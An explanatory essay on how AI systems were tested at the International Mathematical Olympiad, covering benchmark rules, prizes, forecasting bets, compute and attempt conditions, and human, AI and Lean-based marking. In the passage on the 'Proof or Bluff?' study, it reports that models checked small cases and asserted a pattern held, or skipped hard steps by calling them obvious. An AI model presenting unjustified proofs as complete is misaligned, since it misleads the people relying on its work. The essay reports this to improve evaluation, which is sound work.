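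The IMO's greatest weakness as a test has always been that shortcuts can solve some of its problems. A program can place a geometry figure on a grid, turn each condition into an equation in the coordinates, and check mechanically whether the equations imply the conclusion. Myers explained the limits of this method in *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (Renshaw, 2023). Many olympiad problems depend on details that such equations miss. For example, Problem 2 in 2023 asks for a proof that two lines meet on the internal bisector of a particular angle of a triangle, and the equations can't distinguish the internal bisector from the external one.

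Other shortcuts exist in algebra. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), one reader points out that any program that can write an expression as a sum of squares has a one-line proof of Problem 3 from 2005. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, says that the IMO Jury ignores brute-force methods that would take good contestants more than a few hours. That is sensible for contestants working by hand, but a computer can do the same calculation in seconds.

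### How the olympiad became a target

De Moura announced the IMO Grand Challenge on the Lean forum on 7 September 2019. In *IMO Grand Challenge* (de Moura, 2019), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that he "just laughed" when someone raised the idea at a conference that April, because computers seemed so far from being able to do it. He later joined the team. Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, who founded the challenge, told Quanta Magazine that he saw olympiad problems as the hardest kind that clever people can learn to solve fairly reliably.

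The aim was to build an AI that could win a gold medal. The IMO Grand Challenge page proposed these rules:

- The contest is *formal-to-formal*. The system receives each problem in Lean and must return a proof in Lean.
- Lean must be able to check each proof within 10 minutes, about as long as a human marker would need. There is no partial credit.
- The system gets the same time as the contestants, but can use any amount of computing power.
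- The developers must publish the system's code before the first day of the contest, and other people must be able to reproduce the result easily. The system can't use the internet.

Selsam gave the reasons in *F2F* (Commelin, 2019). He wanted everyone to agree on the scoring in advance, and feared that human judges would leave room for argument afterwards. But he also wanted proofs with real ideas in them. He worried that a *decision procedure*, a mechanical method that settles every problem of a certain type, might win gold with long proofs that nobody could follow. He would consider that "more a quirk of the test than progress in AI". The 10-minute limit was partly a defence against such proofs, but a crude one, since it restricts how much work Lean has to do and only indirectly tests how much insight a proof contains.

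Selsam hoped the contest would guide research as chess had for decades before Deep Blue. By 2021 he wanted it to become the ImageNet of the 2020s, referring to the image-recognition benchmark that helped start the boom in neural networks. He expected the committee to accept a win by a team that used ordinary language, and he asked people not to "over-claim" from results on past problems before they had done well on a new IMO.

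The formal approach soon lost its lead. In January 2023, Buzzard said that as far as he knew the committee was no longer active. Selsam had come to see formal systems as "the underdog", because they needed a lot of human preparation while language models kept improving as developers made them bigger. He was right about the IMO, where language models writing ordinary proofs reached the first gold-level scores in 2025.

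XTX Markets, a London trading firm, also launched the $10 million AIMO Prize in November 2023, announced in *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*. Half of the fund is for the first publicly shared model that performs at gold-medal standard in an approved competition. Systems were to read the problems in the same form as contestants and write solutions that an expert panel could mark. Buzzard preferred this format to the Grand Challenge's rules because he had never worked out how to express "determine" problems in Lean. But it brought back human markers, and Myers suggested a length limit so that nobody would have to read a 1,000-page proof.

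The rest of the fund pays for easier steps along the way, which the Grand Challenge lacked. XTX Markets lists a first progress prize of $131,000, awarded in 2024 to Numina, a French non-profit, and a second of $262,000, awarded in 2025 to a team that included NVIDIA researchers. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) reports more than 4,000 teams and over $2.5 million in awards in 2026. That June, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a competition for fully open models, with six IMO-style problems and proofs marked by experts.

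The openness rule serves a different purpose from the other rules. Publishing a model makes it easier for other people to check and build on, but doesn't make it better at mathematics. When the prize launched, Jason Rute, a regular on the Lean forum, predicted that a company might win gold with a secret system that didn't qualify, and that other teams would then rush to reproduce the result in public. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level in 2025 with unreleased models, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) followed a year later with trained models, data and code that anyone can download. The date when AI first reached gold level therefore has to come from the secret systems, because the prize only tracks when such a system became available to everyone.

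### Using the contest to test a disagreement

A task with a clear outcome can also help people test a much larger disagreement. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, had long disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely. In an exchange in November 2021, they looked for an event that they predicted differently and could check soon, and settled on the IMO.

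Christiano first estimated a 4% chance that a system would solve the hardest problem on the exam. For gold, he wrote, "Maybe I'll go 8%". Yudkowsky put the chance at "at least 16%". Christiano's 2022 post records their positions as under an 8% chance and over a 16% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold, under the Grand Challenge's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. He later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

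Suppose a neutral observer starts out thinking that Yudkowsky and Christiano are equally likely to be the better guide. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result should move her odds from 1:1 to 2:1 in Yudkowsky's favour.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Observer's new probability that Yudkowsky is the better guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 67% |
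| No AI wins gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | 48% |

Christiano said in advance that Yudkowsky would earn 1 bit of credit if AI won gold, and that he himself would earn an eighth of a bit if it didn't. A bit is one doubling of the odds. The observer would need five independent results like this one, all favoring Yudkowsky, to become more than 95% confident in Yudkowsky's view.

Even 67% is probably too high. That figure depends on the assumption that each man's forecast follows from his general view of AI, but both forecasts were partly guesses about a contest that neither man had studied much. Suppose the observer thinks there is only a 50% chance that the forecasts reflect those general views, and otherwise expects a 12% chance of gold whichever man is right. Her probabilities of gold under the two views become 10% and 14%, and her 67% falls to 58%. One commenter would have moved the odds by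 a factor of only 1.05, which gives 51%. Christiano accepted that it would be reasonable not to update much.

He had also said that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer, or on whether trends continue, because there was hardly a trend to extend. Those questions were closer to the original disagreement, but the two men hadn't found a prediction about them on which they clearly differed. After the 2025 result, one reader admitted losing track of which views had produced the disagreement.

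Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely. Another commenter had given it a 30% chance, and by the same arithmetic the result favours that commenter over Yudkowsky by nearly as much as it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano.

The wording also nearly caused trouble. Christiano and Yudkowsky had written "by end of 2025" at one point and "before the IMO" at another, and Yudkowsky had dismissed the open-source rule as a "foolish little real-world obstacle". On the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked that the outcome depend on whether an AI built before the contest could get gold. The market eventually resolved to yes, with his agreement.

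The bet was still worth making because Christiano had said beforehand that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. Without a statement like that, a forecaster can easily decide afterward that he had expected the result all along.

### From human winners to machine winners

People often draw a stronger conclusion from a gold medal than Christiano did. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

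1. People who win gold at the IMO are highly intelligent.
2. The link between winning gold and being intelligent also holds for AI systems.
3. This system reached a gold-medal score.
4. Therefore, this system is highly intelligent.

Few people would dispute the first premise, at least in the everyday sense of "intelligent". The third depends on the rules and the marking. The argument rests mostly on the second, which people usually leave unsaid. For example, XTX Markets (2023) called a gold medal "a predictor of future achievement" when it launched its prize for machines, but any evidence for that comes from human medallists. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* goes much further, suggesting that once AI beats humans at mathematics, nothing fundamental will be left.

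Among people, skill at olympiad problems comes with other abilities because people have similar brains and similar upbringings. A teenager who can prove a hard theorem has also learned to hold a conversation, follow a story and cross a road. The IMO doesn't test these abilities because contestants can be assumed to have them. An AI developer, however, can build a system that has one ability without the others.

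Christiano ran into this problem when choosing his bet. He noted that, among people, winning gold is closely correlated with solving the hardest problems, but for machines the connection looked "quite noisy". A machine might earn enough points for gold from problems that are hard for people but easy for software.

AI researchers had already made the same inference about chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon, three of the field's founders, wrote in 1958 that efforts to program chess gave an indication of progress towards intelligent machines. They thought anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*.

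Douglas Hofstadter also linked chess skill to general intelligence, but he made a different forecast. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It couldn't discuss poetry or play draughts. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, explained that chess programs depend on each position having only a limited number of moves worth following up, so their methods didn't carry over to games such as Go. Before Deep Blue, every world-class chess player was human, so nobody could see which other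 human abilities the game required.

Chess results can still be evidence of a broader capability, depending on how a system achieves them. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), starting with only the rules of each game. Its chess victories are better evidence of a general method than Deep Blue's, but much of that evidence comes from its results in Go and shogi.

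### A narrow system at the olympiad

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, solves olympiad geometry problems but no other kind, which is not true of any human contestant. Its symbolic engine applies fixed rules of geometry to the figure and lists everything that follows. If the list doesn't include the statement to prove, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine runs again. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for instance, the model can add the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two matching halves, which lets the engine prove that the angles are equal.

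On 30 geometry problems from past olympiads, AlphaGeometry solved 25, while the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. A person with that record could almost certainly solve some algebra problems too, but AlphaGeometry couldn't attempt any, and someone had to translate each geometry problem into its notation first. *AI achieves silver medal standard* reports that at the 2024 IMO, AlphaGeometry's successor solved only the geometry problem, and a separate system, AlphaProof, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem.

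*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) describes an even simpler program, which solved 21 of the same 30 problems on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes each. It combines older rule-based methods with a technique the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun developed in the 1970s for proving geometry theorems with polynomial equations, and it learned nothing from data. Since such a program can rival a silver medallist in geometry, that level of performance alone does not seem enough to call a machine intelligent.

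The full contest offers some protection against this. A perfect geometry program would earn at most 14 points in a year with two geometry problems, short of the 16 needed for a bronze medal in 2026. But a developer could combine several specialised programs. A commenter on Christiano's bet worked through the 2015 paper, whose five easiest problems were two in geometry that can be solved by calculation, an easy one in combinatorics, an equation to solve in whole numbers and an equation whose unknown is a function. A collection of specialised programs might have scored 35 on that paper without coming close to solving the sixth problem.

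The gold-level systems of 2025 are harder to dismiss in this way. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OpenAI's as an experimental general-purpose reasoning model. If the same model can also write software and summarise a contract, the second premise is more plausible for it than for AlphaGeometry. But a tester has to check those abilities separately, because the olympiad score would be the same if the model had neither.

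### Moved goalposts and corrected tests

Defenders of AI commonly reply that critics redefine intelligence every time a machine succeeds. Hofstadter quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's joke that AI is whatever nobody has managed yet. The complaint is often fair. In 2020, Quanta Magazine wrote that IMO problems often require a flash of insight that was hard, if not impossible, for the AI of the time. Someone who agreed then, and now says that the olympiad only ever needed pattern-matching, should give a reason for changing their mind other than the AI's success.

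A machine's success sometimes shows that a task was a poor proxy, and testers should be able to say so. Their correction is more likely to be honest if someone raised the objection before the machine succeeded. Selsam wrote in 2019 that he would discount a gold won by an incomprehensible decision procedure. If a machine had won that way, he could have discounted the result without changing his criteria. But he couldn't fairly have rejected a win in ordinary language, because he had said in 2021 that it should count.

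An objection raised afterwards can also be sound if the critic names the shortcut and predicts where the system will fail. The claim "Deep Blue wins by searching chess positions very fast, so it will be useless at other tasks" was checkable and true. A critic who says "It doesn't really understand chess" has predicted nothing without also saying what Deep Blue would do differently if it did. A critic who proposes a better test should also say what result on it would change her mind.

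The correction has to apply to failures too. If a perfect score at the IMO is no evidence that a system can reason, then a score of zero was no evidence that earlier systems couldn't. A critic who cited the zeros therefore has to give the later scores some weight, and an enthusiast who celebrates a gold medal as proof of reasoning can't dismiss a poor result on the next contest as bad luck with the problems.

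Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) plays down the gold-level scores a few weeks after the companies announced them. It argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. Others can check this argument by assessing how hard the six problems were. Its author had also set out before the contest what the results might show, so the article is less open to the charge of moving the goalposts than its timing might suggest.

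## Setting the rules and grading the answers

Every IMO contestant works alone with pen and paper and has four and a half hours to solve three problems. A tester who gives the problems to an AI system has to decide how it receives them, how long it can run and on how many computers, which tools it can use, how many attempts it gets, and who picks the attempt that counts. The tester also has to decide how much people can help and who marks the proofs.

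In July 2025, as the first gold-level AI scores were coming out, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating the capability of AI as a single quantity. What a tool can do, he wrote, varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets and with how people report the results. He illustrated this with a team leader who changes the rules for six human contestants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reprints the whole post in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The leader could:

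- give the students several days for each problem
- rewrite the problems in a form that the students find easier
- let them use calculators, textbooks, proof-checking software or the internet
- let all six work on the same problem and share their progress
- nudge them towards good approaches and away from dead ends
- submit only the best of their six solutions to each problem
- withdraw without telling anyone if none of the solutions is good enough.

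The students would still write every solution themselves. But Tao thought some of these changes could let a team reliably reach gold when it might not always reach bronze under the normal rules. AI testers have made most of these changes in some form.

### How the system receives the problems

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 needed each problem in formal notation, so people translated the problems by hand, as the programmer Simon Willison writes on his blog.

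How much a translator helps depends on the problem. Problem 5 that year, which vEnhance helped to mark, is about Turbo the snail, who has to get from the top row to the bottom row of a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row in between hides a monster, and Turbo goes back to the top whenever he meets one. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can reach the bottom. Contestants have to turn this story into mathematics themselves, but a translator did that for AlphaProof by defining in Lean what an attempt is and what Turbo can learn from it. AlphaProof still failed to solve the problem. A translator adds little to an algebra problem that already consists of an equation and a condition.

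OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped this step in 2025. Their systems read the official problem statements and wrote proofs in ordinary language, as contestants do.

### Time, computing power and tools

DeepMind's 2024 systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. Timothy Gowers, one of the two mathematicians who marked the solutions, said at the time that human contestants would also have scored higher with that much time per problem. In 2025, both companies' systems finished within the contest's time limit, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

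A time limit restricts a machine much less than a person, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. A thousand copies running for one 4.5-hour session do 4,500 hours of work, or more than six months without a break. Tao compared this to putting the students in an expensive machine in which months or years pass during the exam. Google DeepMind's 2025 system explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before giving an answer (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI said how much computing power its system used.

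Mowshowitz thinks this is fair because AI systems can also work in parallel outside the contest, so parallel work should count as part of what they can do. He also says that almost any high-school student would still score zero even with nearly all of Tao's changes in force. This is a good answer for someone who wants to use the system and can afford it, but it doesn't help someone comparing two companies when one may have spent a hundred times as much as the other. Mowshowitz accepts that Tao's concerns matter for comparisons between models.

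Other limits are easier to compare than hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a run on the 2026 problems with a limit of 256,000 *tokens* of output. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is very roughly the length of two novels. Another option is to report the price. Cline, a company that makes software for running AI models as coding assistants, did so in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Its run of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that anyone can download, scored 30 points for $0.12, while Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20. But Cline made several attempts with every model and counted the price of only the best run, so these figures understate what it spent to get those scores.

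Tools can change what the test measures. On the sunny-lines problem from 2025, a short program could try every arrangement for small values of n and find the pattern in seconds, though it wouldn't prove that the pattern holds for all n. Lean would help much more, because a system could use it to check its proof before submitting. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said their 2025 systems used no tools and had no internet access.

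The Chinese company Xiaohongshu allowed tools in 2026. Its developers say they ran a version of their model inside a *scaffold*, which is software that samples, checks, selects or combines a model's answers. According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), this scaffold generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The model the company released in August came without the scaffold, so people who download it shouldn't expect the same score.

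### How many attempts, and who chooses

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and makes 32 independent attempts. The chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. A person who can recognise a correct proof could therefore get a full solution from this model about four times in five. If the model submits one of its attempts at random, it will be right only 5% of the time. If it can partly tell its good proofs from its bad ones, its success rate will be between 5% and 81%. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that misreads a problem once will often misread it again, so the gain from extra attempts is usually smaller.

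Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares this "best-of-n" method to several students who work alone, then meet and submit only the best solution. The comparison is fair, but it matters a lot who chooses the solution. In *MaxProof*, a single model writes candidate proofs, looks for errors, improves the proofs and ranks them in a tournament, and only the winner goes to the markers. The model scored 35 on the 2025 problems, partly because it could spot its own mistakes, as a contestant does when she checks her work.

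Cline instead had several attempts marked and kept the highest mark for each problem. Contestants can't choose this way, because they don't know their marks when they decide what to submit. The resulting total shows what a model can do at its best, but it overstates what a user would get from one attempt.

A system may also submit nothing. OpenAI's 2025 model produced no solution to Problem 6, and Alexander Wei, who led the work, said the model had recognised that it didn't have a correct one. A blank page and a convincing wrong proof both score 0, but someone may spend hours finding the error in the proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt asked which of these the gold-level systems had produced, because he thought the answer was important for judging how useful they would be to mathematicians.

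Anthropic avoided having to choose which solutions to grade by having Claude Opus 5 write four for each problem and marking all 24, and the markers accepted every one. That is stronger evidence than a single perfect paper, though a system that scored 42 only half the time would still do so four times in a row about once in 16. One of the 24 solutions came from a second attempt, which a contestant who runs out of time doesn't get. The model had used up its token limit on the first attempt, so Anthropic ran it again with a setting that made it think for less time.

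The best evidence of how much a scaffold can matter comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run MathArena, a benchmark that tests AI models on each year's new problems from recurring mathematics contests. On the 2025 IMO, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 32 attempts at each problem and submitted the best. It scored 31.6%, or about 13 points, well below the 19 needed for bronze. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang then put the same model in a scaffold that made it check its solutions for errors and rewrite them. It solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

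The pipeline also improved the results of two other models. Grok-4 had scored 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1% with the best of 32 attempts, and each solved five problems with the pipeline. Some of the improvement may have come from Huang and Yang building the pipeline after the problems were public, or from different people marking the solutions, but these seem unlikely to explain a difference of more than 20 points. Anyone asking whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could win gold in 2025 therefore has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model with the pipeline.

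The gap persists in newer models. Kimi K3 scored 35 on the 2026 problems in Cline's test, but other testers have reported 42, including *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, which used a scaffold.

### Human help and failures nobody hears about

Google DeepMind gave its 2025 system a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and put general hints for IMO problems in its instructions. Mowshowitz says this is far less specialised preparation than contestants get, which seems right. Most contestants have had coaches for years, and nobody thinks their medals are less valid for it. The contest forbids help once the exam has started, so a sensible rule for AI systems would allow any general preparation but no help that depends on the particular problems.

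Software faults make this rule harder to apply. Cline found that some models had lost points because of bugs in how its software submitted their answers, so it fixed the bugs and reran the models. That was reasonable, since a mathematics test shouldn't penalise a model for a submission bug. But testers are more likely to look for a fault after a low score than after a high one. If they rerun only the low-scoring attempts, scores will drift upwards even when every repair is justified.

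A company can also keep quiet about a failure, as the team leader does at the end of Tao's list. The remedy, as Myers argued in 2023, is for entrants to declare in advance that they are taking part. Tao said he wouldn't comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition.

In 2025 the arrangements for setting the rules and grading the answers were still informal. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the IMO had emailed the company about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said that nobody offered it a version in that form. The company ran its own test instead and announced the result after the closing ceremony. Google DeepMind, which had arranged for the IMO to mark its solutions, waited until the following Monday to announce its result.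 The public might never have learned of OpenAI's test if its model had solved only two problems.

The IMO's organisers said in 2025 that they couldn't check how much computing power AI companies had used or whether people had intervened. An official mark therefore certifies only the proofs, not the conditions in which the system wrote them.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

These are the main results, with their conditions:

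| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Conditions | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Problems in formal notation; from minutes to three days per problem | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Official wording, contest time limit, no tools, parallel solutions | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | Official wording, contest time limit, no tools; number of attempts undisclosed | Three former IMO medallists whom OpenAI engaged |
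| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro on MathArena | About 13 | Ordinary language, best of 32 attempts | Human judges |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's pipeline | Five problems solved | Repeated checking and rewriting | Huang and Yang |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 (company claim) | Time limit, no human intervention | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Version of dots3-note Preview (Xiaohongshu) | 42 (company claim) | Scaffold with tools, time limit, no human intervention | IMO organisers, according to the company |
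| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 (company claim) | No tools or scaffold; four solutions per problem; 256,000-token limit | Three AI models, plus human experts for one solution per problem |
| 2026 | Four models in Deedy Das's test | 42 each | Undisclosed in press reports | AI agents running on Claude |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in Cline's test | 42, 41, 35 and 30 | No internet; best of several attempts on each problem | AI models |

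DeepMind scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold. The rise to 35 the next year understates the improvement, because the 2025 systems didn't need the problems translated by hand and took hours instead of days.

The scores from Huawei and Xiaohongshu are harder to assess. The Straits Times (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and then had a limited time to submit their solutions. It quotes Xiaohongshu as saying that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for marking. Jurnalul (2026), a Romanian newspaper, treats the official marking as established but quotes only company statements. In 2025, by contrast, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points. The 2026 scores should count as company claims until the organisers confirm them.

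Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. He reported that all four scored 42. Jurnalul reports that AI agents running on Claude marked the answers, and that much of the press left this out. Neither newspaper gives the time, the cost or the number of attempts, so his results are hard to compare with anyone else's.

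Many of the 2026 results have weaknesses, but not all the same ones. Xiaohongshu's system had tools and a scaffold, while Claude Opus 5 had neither. AI models did most of the marking for Claude Opus 5, but human experts confirmed a complete set of six solutions. Some systems could therefore very likely solve all six problems in 2026, even if any single score is open to question.

### Marking by people

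When coordinators mark a contestant's script, her team leader argues for her, for example by pointing out that an odd paragraph on page three contains the missing step. vEnhance recalls a briefing for the 2024 coordinators that stressed diplomacy, because leaders who enjoy coordination will call it a good IMO even if the buses are late and the food is bad. A machine's script has nobody to argue for it unless the company sends someone.

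The IMO's own markers, who knew the official marking scheme, graded Google DeepMind's 2025 solutions. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark each proof independently, and all three then had to agree on the score. They were well qualified, but OpenAI chose them, they knew that a machine had written the proofs, and they didn't have the IMO's unpublished marking scheme.

The missing scheme probably mattered little, because marking schemes mostly determine how many points an incomplete solution gets, and a complete proof gets 7 under any of them. Whether all five proofs were complete is harder to settle. The gold cut-off was exactly 35 that year, so losing a single point would have turned OpenAI's gold into a silver. Ospanov and colleagues found that good markers can easily differ by that much. OpenAI published its proofs so other mathematicians can check them, which is a better safeguard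 against marking errors than the markers' reputations.

Testers could do better still by mixing machine proofs with typed copies of contestants' answers and not telling the markers which is which. Markers might still recognize some by their writing style.

### When correct answers hid bad proofs

Human marking is slow and expensive, so for years testers mostly used contests that ask for a short answer. By early 2025, leading models did very well on the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues tested whether this skill carried over to proofs. Within hours of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, they gave its six problems to leading models and had experts mark the proofs.

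Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model scored less than 5%, or about 2 points out of 42. The models often checked a few small cases, noticed a pattern and asserted that it always held. They also skipped difficult steps by calling them obvious. Both habits can still produce a correct answer on the AIME, which grades only the final number.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level proofs four months later. But it is still evidence against judging proof-writing by final answers. A tester who looked only at AIME scores in March 2025 would have thought several models were close to olympiad level, even though their proofs received almost no marks.

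### Marking by AI models

Petrov and colleagues also tried having language models do the marking. The models, which couldn't write proofs themselves, couldn't reliably recognise valid ones. They gave credit for unjustified steps and inflated some scores by a factor of up to 20.

Automatic markers have improved since. Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench, a group of benchmarks for olympiad mathematics, includes 60 problems that require full proofs. Half are basic, ranging from below IMO level to medium IMO difficulty. The other half are advanced and make up five complete IMO-style exams, three of them new. Each problem has a detailed marking guide for human and automatic markers. The developers built an automatic marker from Gemini and compared the average score it gave each model in a group with the average from human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced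 ones, where 1 would be perfect.

This is good evidence that the automatic marker can rank models, but correlation doesn't show whether it gives them the right number of points. Suppose human markers give three systems 16, 26 and 36 points, and an automatic marker gives them 21, 31 and 41. The correlation is 1, but with the 2026 gold cut-off of 29, the automatic marker gives gold to the second system, which should have won silver. Similarly, Anthropic notes that on DRACO, a test of research reports, changing the AI judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems.

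Averages also hide mistakes on individual proofs, because a mark that is too high on one problem can cancel a mark that is too low on another. IMO-Bench includes 1,000 human-marked proofs for testing automatic markers one proof at a time. Results on this test were much weaker. Models given only the problem and the proof, without a reference solution or marking guide, correctly sorted only about half of the proofs into four categories ranging from incorrect to fully correct. An IMO paper has six problems, too few for such errors to average out reliably.

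Cline's marking shows how this can affect a medal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked each proof without being told which system had written it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. They had a marking guide and reference solutions, including some in Lean. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 7, 4, 3, 7, 7 and 2 points on the six problems, for its total of 30. The traditional olympiad scale has no marks of 3 or 4. If human markers had given 2 points for each of those two proofs, the total would have been 27 and the medal silver. Recent IMO schemes are more generous with partial credit, so human markers might still have awarded gold, but the AI marks alone aren't enough to tell.

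Anthropic set a stricter standard for Claude Opus 5. A model wrote a marking guide for each problem, and Anthropic checked the guides against published solutions. Three AI models then judged each proof, and a proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it. This protects against an error by one judge, but less well against an error that all three tend to make, and two of the three were Anthropic's own models. Human experts therefore marked the first solution to each problem. Anthropic had specified in advance which solutions they would mark, so it couldn't pick the best ones afterwards. The experts gave all six full marks. Anthropic doesn't name the experts or say whether they were independent of the company.

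For now, the most practical approach seems to be having AI markers read every attempt and people check a sample that the tester has chosen beforehand. People should also mark any proof that could change the medal.

### Checking by Lean

Lean avoids the problem of unreliable markers, but the score still depends on a faithful translation, and a mistake there can make a system look worse or better than it is. The sunny-lines problem says that n is at least 3, and the answer is that 0, 1 or 3 of the lines can be sunny. If the translator leaves out the condition on n, the statement then includes the case n = 2, where 3 sunny lines are impossible because there are only 2 lines. The statement is now false, so no system can prove it, and even an excellent one scores 0. If the translator instead adds a condition that isn't in the original, the problem may become much easier, and a correct proof of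 the wrong statement will earn full marks.

Testers can catch most of these errors by asking two people to translate each problem separately and comparing the results. They should also publish the translation with the proof. Anyone who knows Lean can then check the few lines of the translation, which takes far less work than marking a proof of several pages.

### What to report with a score

Two scores are comparable only if readers can see how the conditions differed. A report of an IMO score should therefore state:

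- the exact model and scaffold, and whether the developers fixed them before the problems came out
- the wording or formal translation that the system received, with any hints and instructions
- the tools and internet access it had
- the running time, computing power and cost, including failed and discarded attempts
- the number of attempts at each problem, and who or what chose the one to submit
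- anything that people did during the test, including repairs and reruns
- who marked the proofs, who engaged them, what marking scheme they used and whether they knew that a machine had written the proofs
- the mark for each problem, with the proofs themselves and a note of any problem that the system left blank
- whether the company announced its entry in advance, and the results of any other systems it tried.

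## Working out what a medal shows

People can agree on how a company got its score and still disagree about what the score means. Shortly before the 2025 IMO, Greg Burnham wrote for Epoch AI about what each possible result would show, and a few weeks later he compared the actual results with what he had written.

### Burnham's forecasts

Burnham began with what AI could already do. DeepMind's specialised systems had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, and the best public language models could solve two of the six on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so only a better result than these would show something new.

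He thought the same medal would mean different things for different systems. AlphaProof might win gold without showing anything new, if that year's problems happened to be solvable by long mechanical calculation. Gold or silver for a language model would show that language models were getting better at writing proofs, which would help mathematicians but perhaps not many other people. He most wanted to see a creative solution, because a system that can go beyond its training in mathematics might also do so in other fields.

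He uses *creativity* to mean coming up with something new instead of applying background knowledge directly. He lists two other things that make the harder olympiad problems hard: *abstraction*, working out general truths about the subject of the problem, and *depth*, the number of steps.

These were his probabilities, with what happened:

| Forecast | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | Unknown: Google announced a result for Deep Think instead |
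| AlphaProof shows impressive creativity | 5% | Unknown |
| At least one language model solves three problems | 60% | Yes: two solved five |
| A language model gives a creative solution, or solves Problem 3 or Problem 6 | 5% | Yes: both solved Problem 3 |

Burnham had warned that Google might not release a result for AlphaProof. A similar formal system from the company Harmonic solved five problems, which is consistent with his 70% forecast, but that forecast was about Google's system.

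That leaves two forecasts with a clear outcome. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Burnham gets 0.16 for the 60% forecast and 0.90 for the 5% one, an average of 0.53. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Two forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster, but the 5% forecast was a clear miss. The 60% forecast was right, but Burnham was too cautious in expecting bronze or silver.

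He was partly unlucky. Problems 3 and 6 are usually the hardest on the paper, but in 2025 Problem 3 was only of medium difficulty. Even so, his 5% forecast looks too low given what he knew beforehand. Deep Think had already solved a medium-hard problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which the coach Evan Chen rated 30 on his difficulty scale. In six of the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024, Chen rated Problem 3 or Problem 6 at 30 or lower. If a language model had an even chance of solving such a problem, the forecast should have been about 12%.

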